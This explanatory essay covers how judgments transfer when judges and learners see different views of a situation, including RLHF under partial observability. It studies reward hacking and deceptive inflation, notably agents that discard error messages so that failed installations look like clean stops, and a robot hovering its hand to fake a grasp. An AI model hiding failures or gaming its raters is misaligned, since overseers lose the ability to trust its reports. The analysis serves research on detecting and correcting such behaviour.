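# When the Judge and the Learner See Different Things: Transferring Judgments Between Representations

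## What the judge sees and what the learner sees

Many machine learning systems train on judgments, such as labels, scores or preferences, that a person or another model gives after examining each example. The judge and the learner often have different inputs. *Seeing Differently, Acting Similarly* (Cai, Ding and colleagues, 2021) introduces the problem with a doctor who makes a diagnosis from a CT or MRI scan, while the model that learns from the doctor's decisions has only data from cheap sensors.

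Let s be a situation, such as a machine part, an X-ray or an attempt at a software task. It has a true worth, w(s), which the people running the training care about but often cannot measure. A view of s is any part or rendering of it, such as a photograph, a log, a summary or a sensor reading. The judge is a person or model that sees one view, J, and gives s a rating, y, based only on J. The learner is the model that trains on these ratings. It sees another view, V, and must predict y from V.

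### The models and the training methods

A learner can be a classifier, a reward model or a policy. A classifier maps its view to a category, or to a probability for each category. A reward model maps its view to a number that predicts the judge's rating. A policy chooses actions or produces outputs, such as steering a car or writing an answer. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at a task.

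Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to train a policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the version for language models. People compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher, and further training adjusts the policy so that its answers score well. The usual assumption is that answer a beats answer b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), where r is the score, so an answer that scores one point higher wins about 73% of comparisons.

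Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student typically minimises a weighted sum of its error on the true labels and its distance from the teacher's predicted probabilities. In cross-modal distillation, the two models receive different kinds of input. Xie, Xu and Sanguinetti (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Criteria for Knowledge Distillation in Multimodal Learning*, mention using teachers trained on biopsies or gene sequences to guide students that have only routine tests. Here the teacher is the judge, and the biopsy is privileged information because the teacher has it during training but the student won't have it when it is used.

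Partial observability means seeing only some of what determines the outcome. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard formulation, in which an observation function maps the full state to what the agent receives, while rewards still depend on the full state. Memory can recover some of the missing information. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) point out in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* that two histories may end in the same observation but have different expected rewards. A reward model that receives only the latest observation cannot tell these histories apart. One that tracks the history can, but any error in its model of how situations unfold carries over into the reward it learns.

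### Three places where a judgment can go wrong

When the judge's view omits something that matters, situations of different worth can look the same to the judge and get the same rating. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally models this blind spot in people who rate software agents from incomplete observations.

The learner's view may omit something the judge used. Situations with different ratings then look the same to the learner, which can only predict the average of their ratings. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information "hidden context". It includes facts about the thing being rated and facts about the raters, such as who they are or which question they saw.

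The remaining danger arises only when a policy trains on the ratings, because a policy, unlike a classifier, changes which situations occur. Training moves the policy toward situations with high ratings, including those whose ratings are too high. Raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

### The average over situations that look alike

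The learner's blind spot has an exact description. Suppose the learner outputs a prediction f(V) and trains to minimise the squared error (y − f(V))². Sort all situations into groups that share the same V. The learner must give one number to each whole group. Write m(V) for the group's average rating. Then, for any f,

E[(y − f(V))²] = E[(y − m(V))²] + E[(m(V) − f(V))²],

where E stands for the average over all situations. The cross term drops out because deviations from a group's average cancel within the group. The first term on the right does not contain f, so no training can reduce it. The second is zero when f(V) = m(V). The best prediction is therefore the expected rating given the learner's view, and the error that remains is the variance of the ratings inside the groups.

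Miller, Goodman and Smyth (1993) prove the same for log loss, or cross-entropy, the usual penalty for training classifiers, in *On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities*. In their example, 90 of 100 patients with the same symptom have the disease, and the trained output is 0.9. This result depends on the loss. If the loss were the fourth power of the error, the best output for those patients would be about 0.68. *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* identifies the general family of losses for which the average is optimal, the Bregman losses, which include squared error. A model too simple to match every group's average gets as close to the averages as it can, with closeness measured by the same loss.

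Actions average in the same way. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove that a student imitating a better-informed teacher learns the teacher's average behaviour given what the student can see. They call the difference between the teacher's behaviour and this average the "imitation gap".

Suppose a factory makes 100 metal parts. Overheating turns a part brown and brittle. The judge looks at a photograph of each part and rates grey parts 1 and brown parts 0. We assume for now that these ratings are correct. The learner receives only each part's weight.

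| Weight | Grey, rated 1 | Brown, rated 0 | Best prediction | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 30 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Medium | 30 | 20 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Heavy | 0 | 20 | 0.0 | 0 |
| All | 60 | 40 | | 12 |

The squared error of 12 comes from the medium parts: 30 × 0.4² + 20 × 0.6². Averaged over 100 parts, it is 0.12 per part. A learner that saw nothing about the parts would predict 0.6 every time and have an error of 0.24, so the weight accounts for half the variance in the ratings. A million more parts in the same proportions would make the estimate of 0.6 more precise but would not change the 0.12. If the factory needs a yes or a no for each part, the learner does best to accept every medium part, and 20 of the 80 parts it accepts are brittle.

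Shah (2026) notes in *Sharp Prediction Regret under Information Restriction* that under log loss, the leftover is the conditional entropy of the rating given the learner's view. For the parts, it averages 0.49 bits, with 0.97 bits for a medium part and zero for the others.

The 0.6 also applies only to this batch. If a different furnace produces medium parts that are mostly brown, the learner's prediction for them will be wrong, and nothing in its view will show the change.

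### Comparisons do not average the same way

The result holds for numerical ratings, but most RLHF for language models uses comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on comparisons in the standard way ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others. This can reverse the order that averaging would give. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and may or may not mention Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of raters are well off and find the information a small nuisance, worth −1, while 20% need it and value it at +10, its average worth is +1.2. Numerical ratings would therefore favour mentioning the grants, but comparisons would favour leaving them out, by 80 to 20.

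The two orderings agree when the hidden influences make every option's worth vary around its average in the same way. In general, though, no method can recover average worth from such comparisons alone, however many there are.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also estimate the size of the blind spot in a real dataset, using the share of variance that the learner's view explains (0.5 for the parts). The dataset consists of chatbot comparisons in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. One version of their method gave a share of 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data. The share fell to 0.53 on the combined data, where the model had no information about which question a rater had answered.

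### When nothing is lost

Transfer is lossless when any two situations that look alike to the learner get the same rating from the judge. The light and heavy parts meet this condition, but the medium ones do not. If the judge is inconsistent, giving the same photograph a 1 on Monday and a 0 on Tuesday, the condition has to be slightly looser, because even a learner with the photograph could not predict the inconsistency. The looser condition is that the conditional mutual information I(y; J | V) is zero, meaning that the judge's view would not help predict the rating once the learner's view is known. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove the matching result for distillation under log loss. The best student reproduces the teacher's predictions averaged over whatever the student cannot see, and the remaining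 loss is a conditional mutual information of this kind.

Cai and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that both views correspond one-to-one with the underlying state. Every policy that works from the expert's view then has an exact counterpart that works from the learner's. This assumption is sufficient for the transfer but not necessary. If the photograph shows scratches that the judge ignores, a learner that never sees them loses nothing. The assumption also guarantees that a counterpart exists without providing a way to find it. For that, their method relies on a limited number of cases in which both views are available together.

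A transfer that loses information can still help the student. Xie and colleagues propose that cross-modal distillation helps when the teacher's and student's internal representations share more information than the student's representation shares with the label. They prove this for a linear model with Gaussian data and a small weight on the teacher. They also tested it on handwritten digits, giving the teacher plain digits and the student digits blended into photographs. Distillation raised the student's accuracy by up to 3.5 percentage points. When they blurred the teacher's images until the condition failed, distillation lowered accuracy by 12 to 46 points. Heavy blur presumably worsens the teacher's predictions too, so the experiment does not isolate shared information as the cause.

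### When the judge sees less

Suppose the photographs and ratings stay the same, but the learner now gets both the photograph and the weight. Suppose also that the light parts are hollow and break under load, which no photograph shows.

| Weight | Parts | Average rating | Share that hold under load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 30 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Medium | 50 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Heavy | 20 | 0.0 | 0 |

The learner can reproduce every rating, so the error that more data cannot remove is zero. Yet half of the 60 parts rated 1 are useless. Checking the learner against fresh ratings from the same judge would not reveal this, because the judge would make the same mistakes again. The learner sees the weight, but nothing in its training connects weight with breakage. A judge who knew that half of all grey parts were hollow could rate each of them 0.5, which would be correct as an average but wrong for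 every individual part.

Now suppose a policy chooses which weight to cast, with the rating as its reward, and each weight keeps its proportions of grey and brown. At the original mix, the average rating is 0.6 and the average worth is 0.3. The policy with the highest rating casts only light parts, which gives a rating of 1.0 but a worth of zero. Casting only medium parts would have given a worth of 0.6. In the earlier version, where light parts were sound, the same policy would have reached a worth of 1.0 even with a learner that could not see colour. The worth is zero here because of what the judge cannot see.

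*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) looks for training steps at which the measured score rises while independently assessed performance falls, and treats them as a working sign of overoptimisation.

 It is not a complete test, since a policy may exploit the score from the very beginning.

The common safeguard in RLHF, which Liu and colleagues describe, is a penalty for moving far from the starting policy. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each option's original share by e^(rating/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the shares to sum to 1. For the parts, τ = 1 gives about 42 light, 47 medium and 10 heavy parts in every hundred, with a rating of 0.71 and a worth of 0.28. At τ = 0.2, the rating is 0.92 and the worth is 0.11. A stronger penalty reduces the loss of worth but doesn't turn it into a gain.

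Real policies have far more than three options, and the reward model adds errors of its own. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high score usually goes with quality early in training, but strong optimisation pushes the policy toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, whose scores depend mostly on superficial features. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a middling score for a bad output can also do harm, by stalling training near that output if the policy already produces it more often than the best one.

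The next nine cases apply these ideas. Robot movements rated from video show ratings being transferred to joint positions, and software agents rated from logs show how a judge's blind spot affects a policy. X-ray models learn from labels extracted from written reports, while depth and sound models learn from image models through paired recordings. Camera-based drivers learn from a teacher with privileged access to the simulator's state, and language models learn from one with a worked solution. Judges assess summaries and arguments without seeing the source. The phone and web agent examples compare several views of the same attempt. Code judged as pictures and speech judged as transcripts show what happens when the judge receives a different rendering of the work.

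## Robot movements rated from video and learned from joint positions

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots using a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of short video clips. RLHF for chatbots later adopted the same procedure.

The raters watched video, but the reward model for the robot tasks received only numbers from the simulator. These included observations, such as the robot's height and the angles and speeds of its joints, and actions, meaning the torque (turning force) each motor applied. The policy used the same observations.

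### Comparing clips of 1.5 seconds

Most raters were contractors, who read a short description of each task. They took three to five seconds per pair to pick the better clip, call a tie or say they couldn't tell. A tie counted as half a win for each clip, and the researchers discarded pairs a rater couldn't judge.

The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, and R is the sum of these numbers over the whole clip. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

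P(1 preferred to 2) = 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)).

This is the logistic curve used for chatbot answers, applied to each clip's summed rewards. A person judges the clip as a whole, but the policy needs a reward at every moment, so fitting requires working out which of the 15 to 60 moments in a clip explain the choice. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answered at random, which lowers the predicted win rate of a clip that leads by 3 points from 95% to 91%.

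People kept comparing clips while the policy trained, so the reward model also learned from the policy's newest behaviour. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, for example, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

On eight standard robot tasks, 700 comparisons per task produced policies that performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. The researchers also taught a robot to do a backflip, which had no standard reward, by making about 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour.

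The standard tasks subtract points for large torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because people can't see torques in a video. The reward model received the torques as input, but the ratings provided little information for learning to penalize them. The close match with the true reward therefore applies to tasks scored only on visible movement.

The edge of the screen could affect the ratings too. In one task, the robot had to balance a pendulum, which sometimes went out of view. Contractors were instructed to prefer an upright pendulum they could see to one they couldn't. A pendulum balanced just off screen would lose that comparison, so a reward model that receives the pendulum's position could learn to give higher rewards for staying on screen.

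### The hand between the camera and the object

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes another robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead held its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position.

A camera image records the direction of each point from the lens but not its distance. A hand that closes around a ball and a hand that hovers in front of it can therefore cover the same part of the picture. If the ball is 100 cm from the camera and the hand hovers 10 cm closer, the hand looks about 11% larger than it would at the ball. Someone watching a second or two of video could easily miss the difference.

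Hovering is presumably easier than grasping, so a policy in training is likely to discover it sooner, and good ratings make it more common. Giving the reward model exact coordinates for the hand and the object would not prevent this, because it would learn that a hand in the hovering position gets good ratings. More comparisons from the same camera wouldn't help either. Lang and colleagues later proved that training on a judge's partial observations can favour policies that only look good to the judge.

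OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help raters estimate depth. Such lines work if the hand's distance changes how the hand and the line overlap. For example, if a line runs between the hovering position and the object, a hovering hand covers the line and a hand that has reached the object is behind it, so raters can tell the two apart. A second camera at the side would have the same effect. OpenAI described the lines as a fix for this problem but gave no success rates.

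### Information that only the raters have

Video can also show things that joint positions leave out. Suppose a robot can pick things up with three grips, and the best grip depends on the object. Raters see the object, but the reward model receives only the joint positions, which show the grip but not the object. The object is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, so the reward model ranks the grips by Borda count, the average share of comparisons each grip wins.

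The values below come from one of their proofs, with the grips and objects added for illustration.

| Grip | Boxes (60% of objects) | Bottles (30%) | Bags (10%) | Average value | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.25 |

Raters compare two grips on the same kind of object and choose the one with the higher value. Grip A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C. Grip B wins only 40% against A but 90% against C, which gives it the highest average. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also count a draw between each option and itself. This makes the shares 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33 and leaves the order unchanged.)

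Most raters here favour the grip with the higher average value in every pair, unlike in the Pell Grant example, where most preferred the option with the lower average. The reward model still ranks B first. It gives each grip a single score, and training sets the scores so that each grip's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. If raters compare each pair equally often, the scores are about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C. These scores imply that B beats A 54% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. A would have ranked first if the comparisons had not included C.

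A policy trained on these scores uses grip B for everything and earns 2.8 on average instead of 6. If the reward model and the policy could both identify the object, the policy could use A for boxes, B for bottles and C for bags, and earn 7.1.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, where the reward model outputs a distribution over each option's value instead of a single score. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts that option a beats option b with probability Φ((μa − μb)/√(σa² + σb²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version learns a probability for each of ten fixed values. A wide distribution suggests that an option's value depends on something missing from the model's input, as with grip A.

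The distribution still can't guarantee the right average. If grip A were worth 3.5 on boxes instead of 10, raters would make the same choices, but A's average value would be 2.1, lower than B's.

The distribution can, however, make a system more cautious. The researchers tested this on their combined helpfulness and harmlessness data. The prompts originally revealed which question a label answered, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data using the other question. This made the hidden context stronger than in the original data. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 25% of the time. Ranking answers by the first percentile of the ten-value distribution, a pessimistic estimate, reduced this to 13%. Accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

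A policy that applied the same caution to the grips would choose C, which has the highest first percentile (2, compared with 1 for B and 0 for A) but the lowest average value.

### Rewards that depend on the history

The robot's earlier readings contain information about some of what raters see in a video, and a reward model with a memory can use it. Christiano and colleagues suggested in a footnote using a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Zolnouri and Cayci analyse reward models whose memory is a belief, meaning a probability for each possible hidden state.

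Suppose a gripper closes on a cloth so thin that the finger positions are the same with or without it. The grasp succeeds half the time. A touch sensor gives one brief reading as the fingers close. It fires in 90% of successful grasps and 20% of misses. When the arm then lifts, a grasped cloth falls out 10% of the time.

If the sensor fires, the probability that the gripper holds the cloth rises from 0.5 to 0.82, then falls to 0.74 after the lift. If it does not fire, the final probability is 0.10. The joint positions are identical in both cases, so if holding the cloth has a reward of 1, a reward model whose only input is the latest positions must give both attempts the overall average, 0.45. Such a model is misspecified, meaning that no choice of its parameters can fit the true expected rewards. A reward model that takes the belief (the probability that the gripper holds the cloth) as input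 can assign 0.74 to the first attempt and 0.10 to the second.

These probabilities depend on the robot's model of its sensor and surroundings. If that model wrongly assumes that the sensor fires in 50% of misses, the 0.74 becomes 0.58, and more comparisons will not correct the error. Zolnouri and Cayci prove an upper bound on the error in the learned reward. One part of the bound is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, and the rest is roughly proportional to √ε, where ε is the average belief error. Once N is on the order of 1/ε, reducing the belief error starts to matter more to the bound than collecting more comparisons.

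Their simulations used between 10 and 50,000 artificial comparisons. The error fell as the number of comparisons grew and was generally larger when the researchers added more belief error. They added this belief error directly, without running a robot or estimating beliefs from sensor readings.

The proof also requires old errors in the belief to fade, and the condition it uses to ensure this generally fails when movements are almost fully predictable, as in many robot simulators. It also assumes that ratings follow the correct belief, computed from the same history the learner has. If a rater sees the cloth fall but no sensor registers it, the rater has information that the belief lacks, so the ratings again depend on hidden context.

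### Reward models that score video

In some recent robot systems, a vision-language model, which accepts images and text, rates the robot's attempts. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained one to score a video of a complete attempt against the task description, from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most of their recordings showed successes, so they created failures by cutting videos short or changing the instruction. For example, they could relabel a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot as a failed attempt to clean the pot.

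They then used the scores to train a real robot arm that had already learned from demonstrations. The judge watched the whole attempt afterwards, while the policy had to choose its movements during the attempt and received a single score at the end. Success rates depended heavily on the source of that score.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
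| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (a Google robotics model) | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger version | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials. The difference between 50% and 75% is five trials, so chance may account for some of it.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a reward model that estimates progress throughout an attempt. The model also learns from comparisons, as the 2017 reward model did, but its comparisons require no human raters. A successful attempt automatically ranks above a failed one, and a normal video ranks above one that runs partly in reverse. This makes failed attempts usable even when nobody has scored their progress. In unfamiliar scenes, adding comparisons raised the agreement between the model's ranking of attempts and the correct ranking from 0.31 to 0.54, on a scale from −1 to 1.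 Adding failed attempts to the training data raised it to 0.64.

The researchers used Robometer to improve π0, a robot policy that works from camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions. On one task, π0's success rate rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes of training. With the smaller version of RoboReward, the success rate reached 55%. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

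The wrong object was visible to the judge, unlike depth in the 2017 grasping videos, so better training could in principle fix the problem. Liang and colleagues attribute Robometer's ability to tell tasks apart partly to training examples that pair a video with the instruction for a different task. But RoboReward's training data also included mismatched instructions, so these examples alone don't explain why Robometer did better.

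*World-Gymnast* (2026) trains the policy inside a model that generates video of what the policy's actions would lead to. OpenAI's GPT-4o receives every third frame and answers 1 for success or 0 for failure. Its prompt includes a warning that the video may contain artifacts. But if the generated video shows a firm grasp where a real object would slip, the frames may not reveal the error, and the policy can earn a reward for a movement that fails on a real robot.

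## Software agents rated from a log that can hide errors

In the grasping videos, the camera's position hid the distance between the hand and the object. A software agent can hide things itself, because its commands also affect what its judge reads. Lang and colleagues analyse an agent that installs programs by typing commands, with the output of each command going to a log. A person compares the agent's attempts by reading only the logs, while the agent sees the full state of the computer.

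The agent first installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. If it tries, it can add `2>/dev/null` to the command, which discards error messages. A successful installation still produces a message, but if the installation fails, the log looks exactly as if the agent had stopped after the drivers.

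| What the agent did after installing the drivers | What the log adds | True return, G |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Nothing | 1 |
| Installed CUDA, errors left visible | Success message | 11 |
| Installed CUDA, errors discarded | Success message | 11 |
| Failed, error visible | Error message | −4 |
| Failed, error discarded | Nothing | −4 − r |

The return G is the total reward of an attempt, measured by the judge's own values. The judge may penalize a hidden failure more than a visible one, and r is the extra penalty. The calculations below use r = 1, as most of the researchers' experiments did.

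### What the judge expects from a log

If a log ends after the drivers, either a failure was hidden or the agent simply stopped. The judge gives these explanations probabilities h and 1 − h. The belief matrix B collects all such probabilities, with a row for each log and a column for each trajectory. Each entry is the probability the judge gives to that trajectory after reading that log, so every row sums to 1.

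Multiplying B by the list of true returns gives B·G, the return the judge expects after reading each log. For the silent log this is (1 − h) × 1 + h × (−5), or 1 − 6h. The judge's comparisons follow the usual logistic curve in these expected returns. In this model, the judge therefore knows what every outcome is worth and can be wrong only about which outcome occurred.

Standard RLHF treats the comparisons as if the judge had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, its reward model gives each trajectory the return the judge would expect from seeing its log, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. Lang and colleagues call this G_obs. Training therefore maximises J_obs(π), the average G_obs of a policy π, although people want a high J(π), its average true return.

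A trajectory's overestimation error, E⁺, is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error, E⁻, is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. Averaging each over the trajectories of a policy π gives E⁺(π) and E⁻(π).

### Hiding a failed installation

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time and the judge thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or an agent that stopped (h = 0.5).

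| Policy after the drivers | J | J_obs | E⁺ | E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Install, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Install, errors discarded | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The truly best policy leaves errors visible, but RLHF trains the agent to discard them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. It occurs when a policy has both a higher overestimation error and a higher J_obs than a reference policy, which here is the truly best one. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

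The two ways of installing CUDA differ only after a failure. A visible failure gets −4 and a silent log gets 1 − h(5 + r), so discarding errors pays whenever

h < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6. A judge who thinks that four out of five silent logs hide a failure still trains the agent to hide failures, because the judge gives a silent log −3.8 and a visible error −4. The threshold is lower for a judge who dislikes hidden failures more, falling to 1/2 with r = 5. The chance of success does not affect the threshold. Simulated agents trained with different values of h and r switched behaviour exactly where the formula predicts.

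A more suspicious judge can cause a different problem. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1. But this leaves a silent log, which a judge with h = 0.9 scores at −4.4 because they suspect it hides a failed installation. Attempting the installation with errors visible has a J_obs of −2.5, the highest of the three policies, so RLHF selects it instead.

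This is overjustification, meaning that the policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference but also a lower true return. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting explaining last week's work, so that the adviser is well informed but there is no time left to plan the next steps.

No level of suspicion would lead to the right policy here. Trying with errors discarded always has a higher J_obs than stopping, since a failure leaves the same log and a success adds a message the judge rates well. The agent hides its failures when suspicion is below the threshold and installs openly when it is above. It never learns to stop unless success is impossible.

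### A log that is silent about success

In the researchers' other example, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installer reports only errors, so the log looks the same whether the installation succeeds or the agent never tries it. The agent can add a `--verbose` option, which prints a long record that the judge would rather not read.

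Once Python is installed, installing NumPy adds 5 to the payoff, a failed attempt subtracts 1, and stopping leaves it unchanged. The long record subtracts r, again set to 1. Let q be the probability the judge assigns to a silent success when the log mentions only Python. If NumPy installs half the time, the policies compare as follows.

| Policy after Python | J | J_obs if q = 0.9 | J_obs if q = 0.1 |
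|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install, default log | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install, verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the judge is trusting, the agent stops and gets credit for a library it never installed; if not, it prints the verbose log to prove that it did the work. The switch comes at q = (p(6 − r) − 1)/5, or 0.3 here, where p is the chance of success. The simulated agents followed this formula in all but four cases, where they chose the verbose log although the formula predicted stopping.

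Installing with the default log is the best policy, but it doesn't maximize J_obs for any value of q. A successful install leaves the same log as stopping, and a failed install leaves a worse one, so stopping always has the higher J_obs.

Lang and colleagues show that even a judge who knows about the problem cannot always correct it by rating logs strategically. Suppose an agent can skip a backup, save one on the same disk, or save one at another site. Saving on the same disk always works. Saving at another site is safer, but it fails 1% of the time and then leaves no backup. A successful backup of either kind produces the same log message. If the judge prefers logs with the message, the agent uses the same disk, because that never fails. If the judge prefers logs without it, the agent skips the backup. No ordering of these logs makes the other site the best choice.

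### Why one of the two failures must occur

Let π* be a policy that is best by true return but not by J_obs, and let π_obs be best by J_obs but not by true return. Lang and colleagues' Theorem 4.5 states that π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to π*. The theorem assumes that observations are deterministic, so each state always produces the same observation.

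The proof takes a few lines. At most one of the two errors is above zero for any trajectory, so E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Going from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J rises. Since this difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, E⁺ must rise or E⁻ must fall. A rise in both E⁺ and J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in both E⁻ and J is overjustification. When the CUDA agent starts discarding errors, for example, J_obs rises by 1, J falls by 0.5, and E⁺ rises by 1.5. The agent that stops after Python shows both failures, since stopping is overrated by 4.5 and the policy it replaces was underrated by 0.25.

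The assumption about observations ensures that training maximises J_obs. If one trajectory could produce several logs at random, the reward model would have to fit win rates averaged over those logs. Because the logistic curve is nonlinear, the fitted value could differ from the average of the judge's expected returns.

The converse of the theorem does not hold. An overrated policy can still be the best one available, so inflated ratings alone do not show that training chose the wrong policy. Lang and colleagues give a case in which the judge overrates an action because it looks the same as a better one, but the better one goes wrong so often that the overrated action is the right choice.

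### Correcting for what the judge believes

If the system that trains the agent had access to the judge's beliefs, it could try to work backwards from the ratings to the true returns. This is possible for NumPy. The visible outcomes show how much a failed attempt lowers the return, so the system can add that amount to the value of the log "Python, then a failed NumPy installation" to get the value of stopping. Suppose the judge values the silent log at 4.5 more than stopping and thinks NumPy is installed with probability 0.9. Then NumPy must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5, which is correct.

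It is not possible for CUDA. The judge sees the same message after a successful installation whether or not the agent discarded errors, so the ratings reveal only the average of the two returns. If the judge considers both equally likely, these two possibilities lead to exactly the same comparisons:

| | Success, errors visible | Success, errors discarded | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True returns | 11 | 11 | 11 |
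| Alternative | 1 | 21 | 11 |

With the other returns unchanged and a 50% chance of success, leaving errors visible is better than discarding them under the true values (3.5 against 3) but worse under the alternative values (−1.5 against 8). A system that learns the alternative values has made no mistake about the judge's beliefs or choices, and more comparisons cannot correct it.

Theorem 5.2 describes this ambiguity in general. Let Γ be the matrix that turns a reward for each state into a return for each trajectory by adding up the rewards along the way. Its image, im Γ, contains every return function that such rewards can produce. The kernel of B, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the judge's beliefs for every log. Raising one successful return by 10 and lowering the other by 10 is such a change. The judge's choices depend on the returns only through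 B·G, so adding an element of ker B leaves all of them the same. Even with the correct B and unlimited comparisons, the true return function is therefore known only up to a constant and an element of

ker B ∩ im Γ.

For NumPy, this intersection contains only zero. The silent log also mixes two outcomes for NumPy, but the agent's other trajectories pass through some of the same states, and their ratings determine the values.

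Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated judge, giving the system the judge's exact beliefs. They trained the reward model on the exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of trajectories. Each setting gave the same result in all ten runs.

| Task | Chance of success | Judge's belief about the silent log | Ordinary RLHF | With the correction | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
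| CUDA | 0.5 | 0.5 hidden failure | Discard errors | Discard errors | Leave errors visible |
| CUDA | 0.1 | 0.9 hidden failure | Leave errors visible | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.9 silent success | Stop | Default log | Default log |
| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.1 silent success | Verbose log | Default log | Default log |

The correction led to the best policy in three of the four settings. It failed in the first because many return functions fitted the comparisons perfectly, and training arrived at one that rewards discarding errors. The other CUDA setting has the same kind of ambiguity, and the researchers attribute the good result there to luck. They also construct a case in which ambiguity can make the correction harmful, because some return functions that fit the judge's choices lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF.

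### When beliefs and logs change

The test gave the system the judge's exact beliefs, which nobody knows for a real person. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned returns, provided there is no ambiguity. But their bound on these errors is weaker when the judge's belief in an outcome is low, because the ratings then contain little information about that outcome's worth. In the last NumPy setting, the judge's belief in a silent success is 0.1. If the system assumed 0.2, it would estimate NumPy's worth at 2.5 instead of 5, and the agent would go back to verbose logs.

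People also don't form a probability for every sequence of states on a computer, especially when a log has thousands of lines. Their beliefs also change. Once the CUDA agent discards all its errors, every silent log hides a failure, and a judge who noticed this would raise h to 1 and rate silent logs −5, below a visible error. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J for a judge who always knows the current policy, understands the environment perfectly and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, but they consider such a judge unrealistic. Real judges presumably fall between this ideal and a judge whose beliefs never change, so the agent can benefit from hiding errors until they notice.

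The model also assumes that the log depends only on the state of the computer, so it leaves out agents that describe their own work, such as a system that manages someone's savings and tells them the balance is growing. In principle, the state could include every message the agent might write, but the belief matrix would then need a row for each message, including ones that persuade the judge in ways nobody has measured.

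Showing the judge more avoids some of these difficulties. If the log included the agent's commands as well as their output, the judge could see that the agent had discarded errors, which would resolve the ambiguity about CUDA. A judge that inspects the computer's final state, as some judges of web agents do, would notice that CUDA was missing. Complete inspection can take a lot of work, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few ratings based on full information with many that are based on logs and take less work.

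### Describing beliefs by their features

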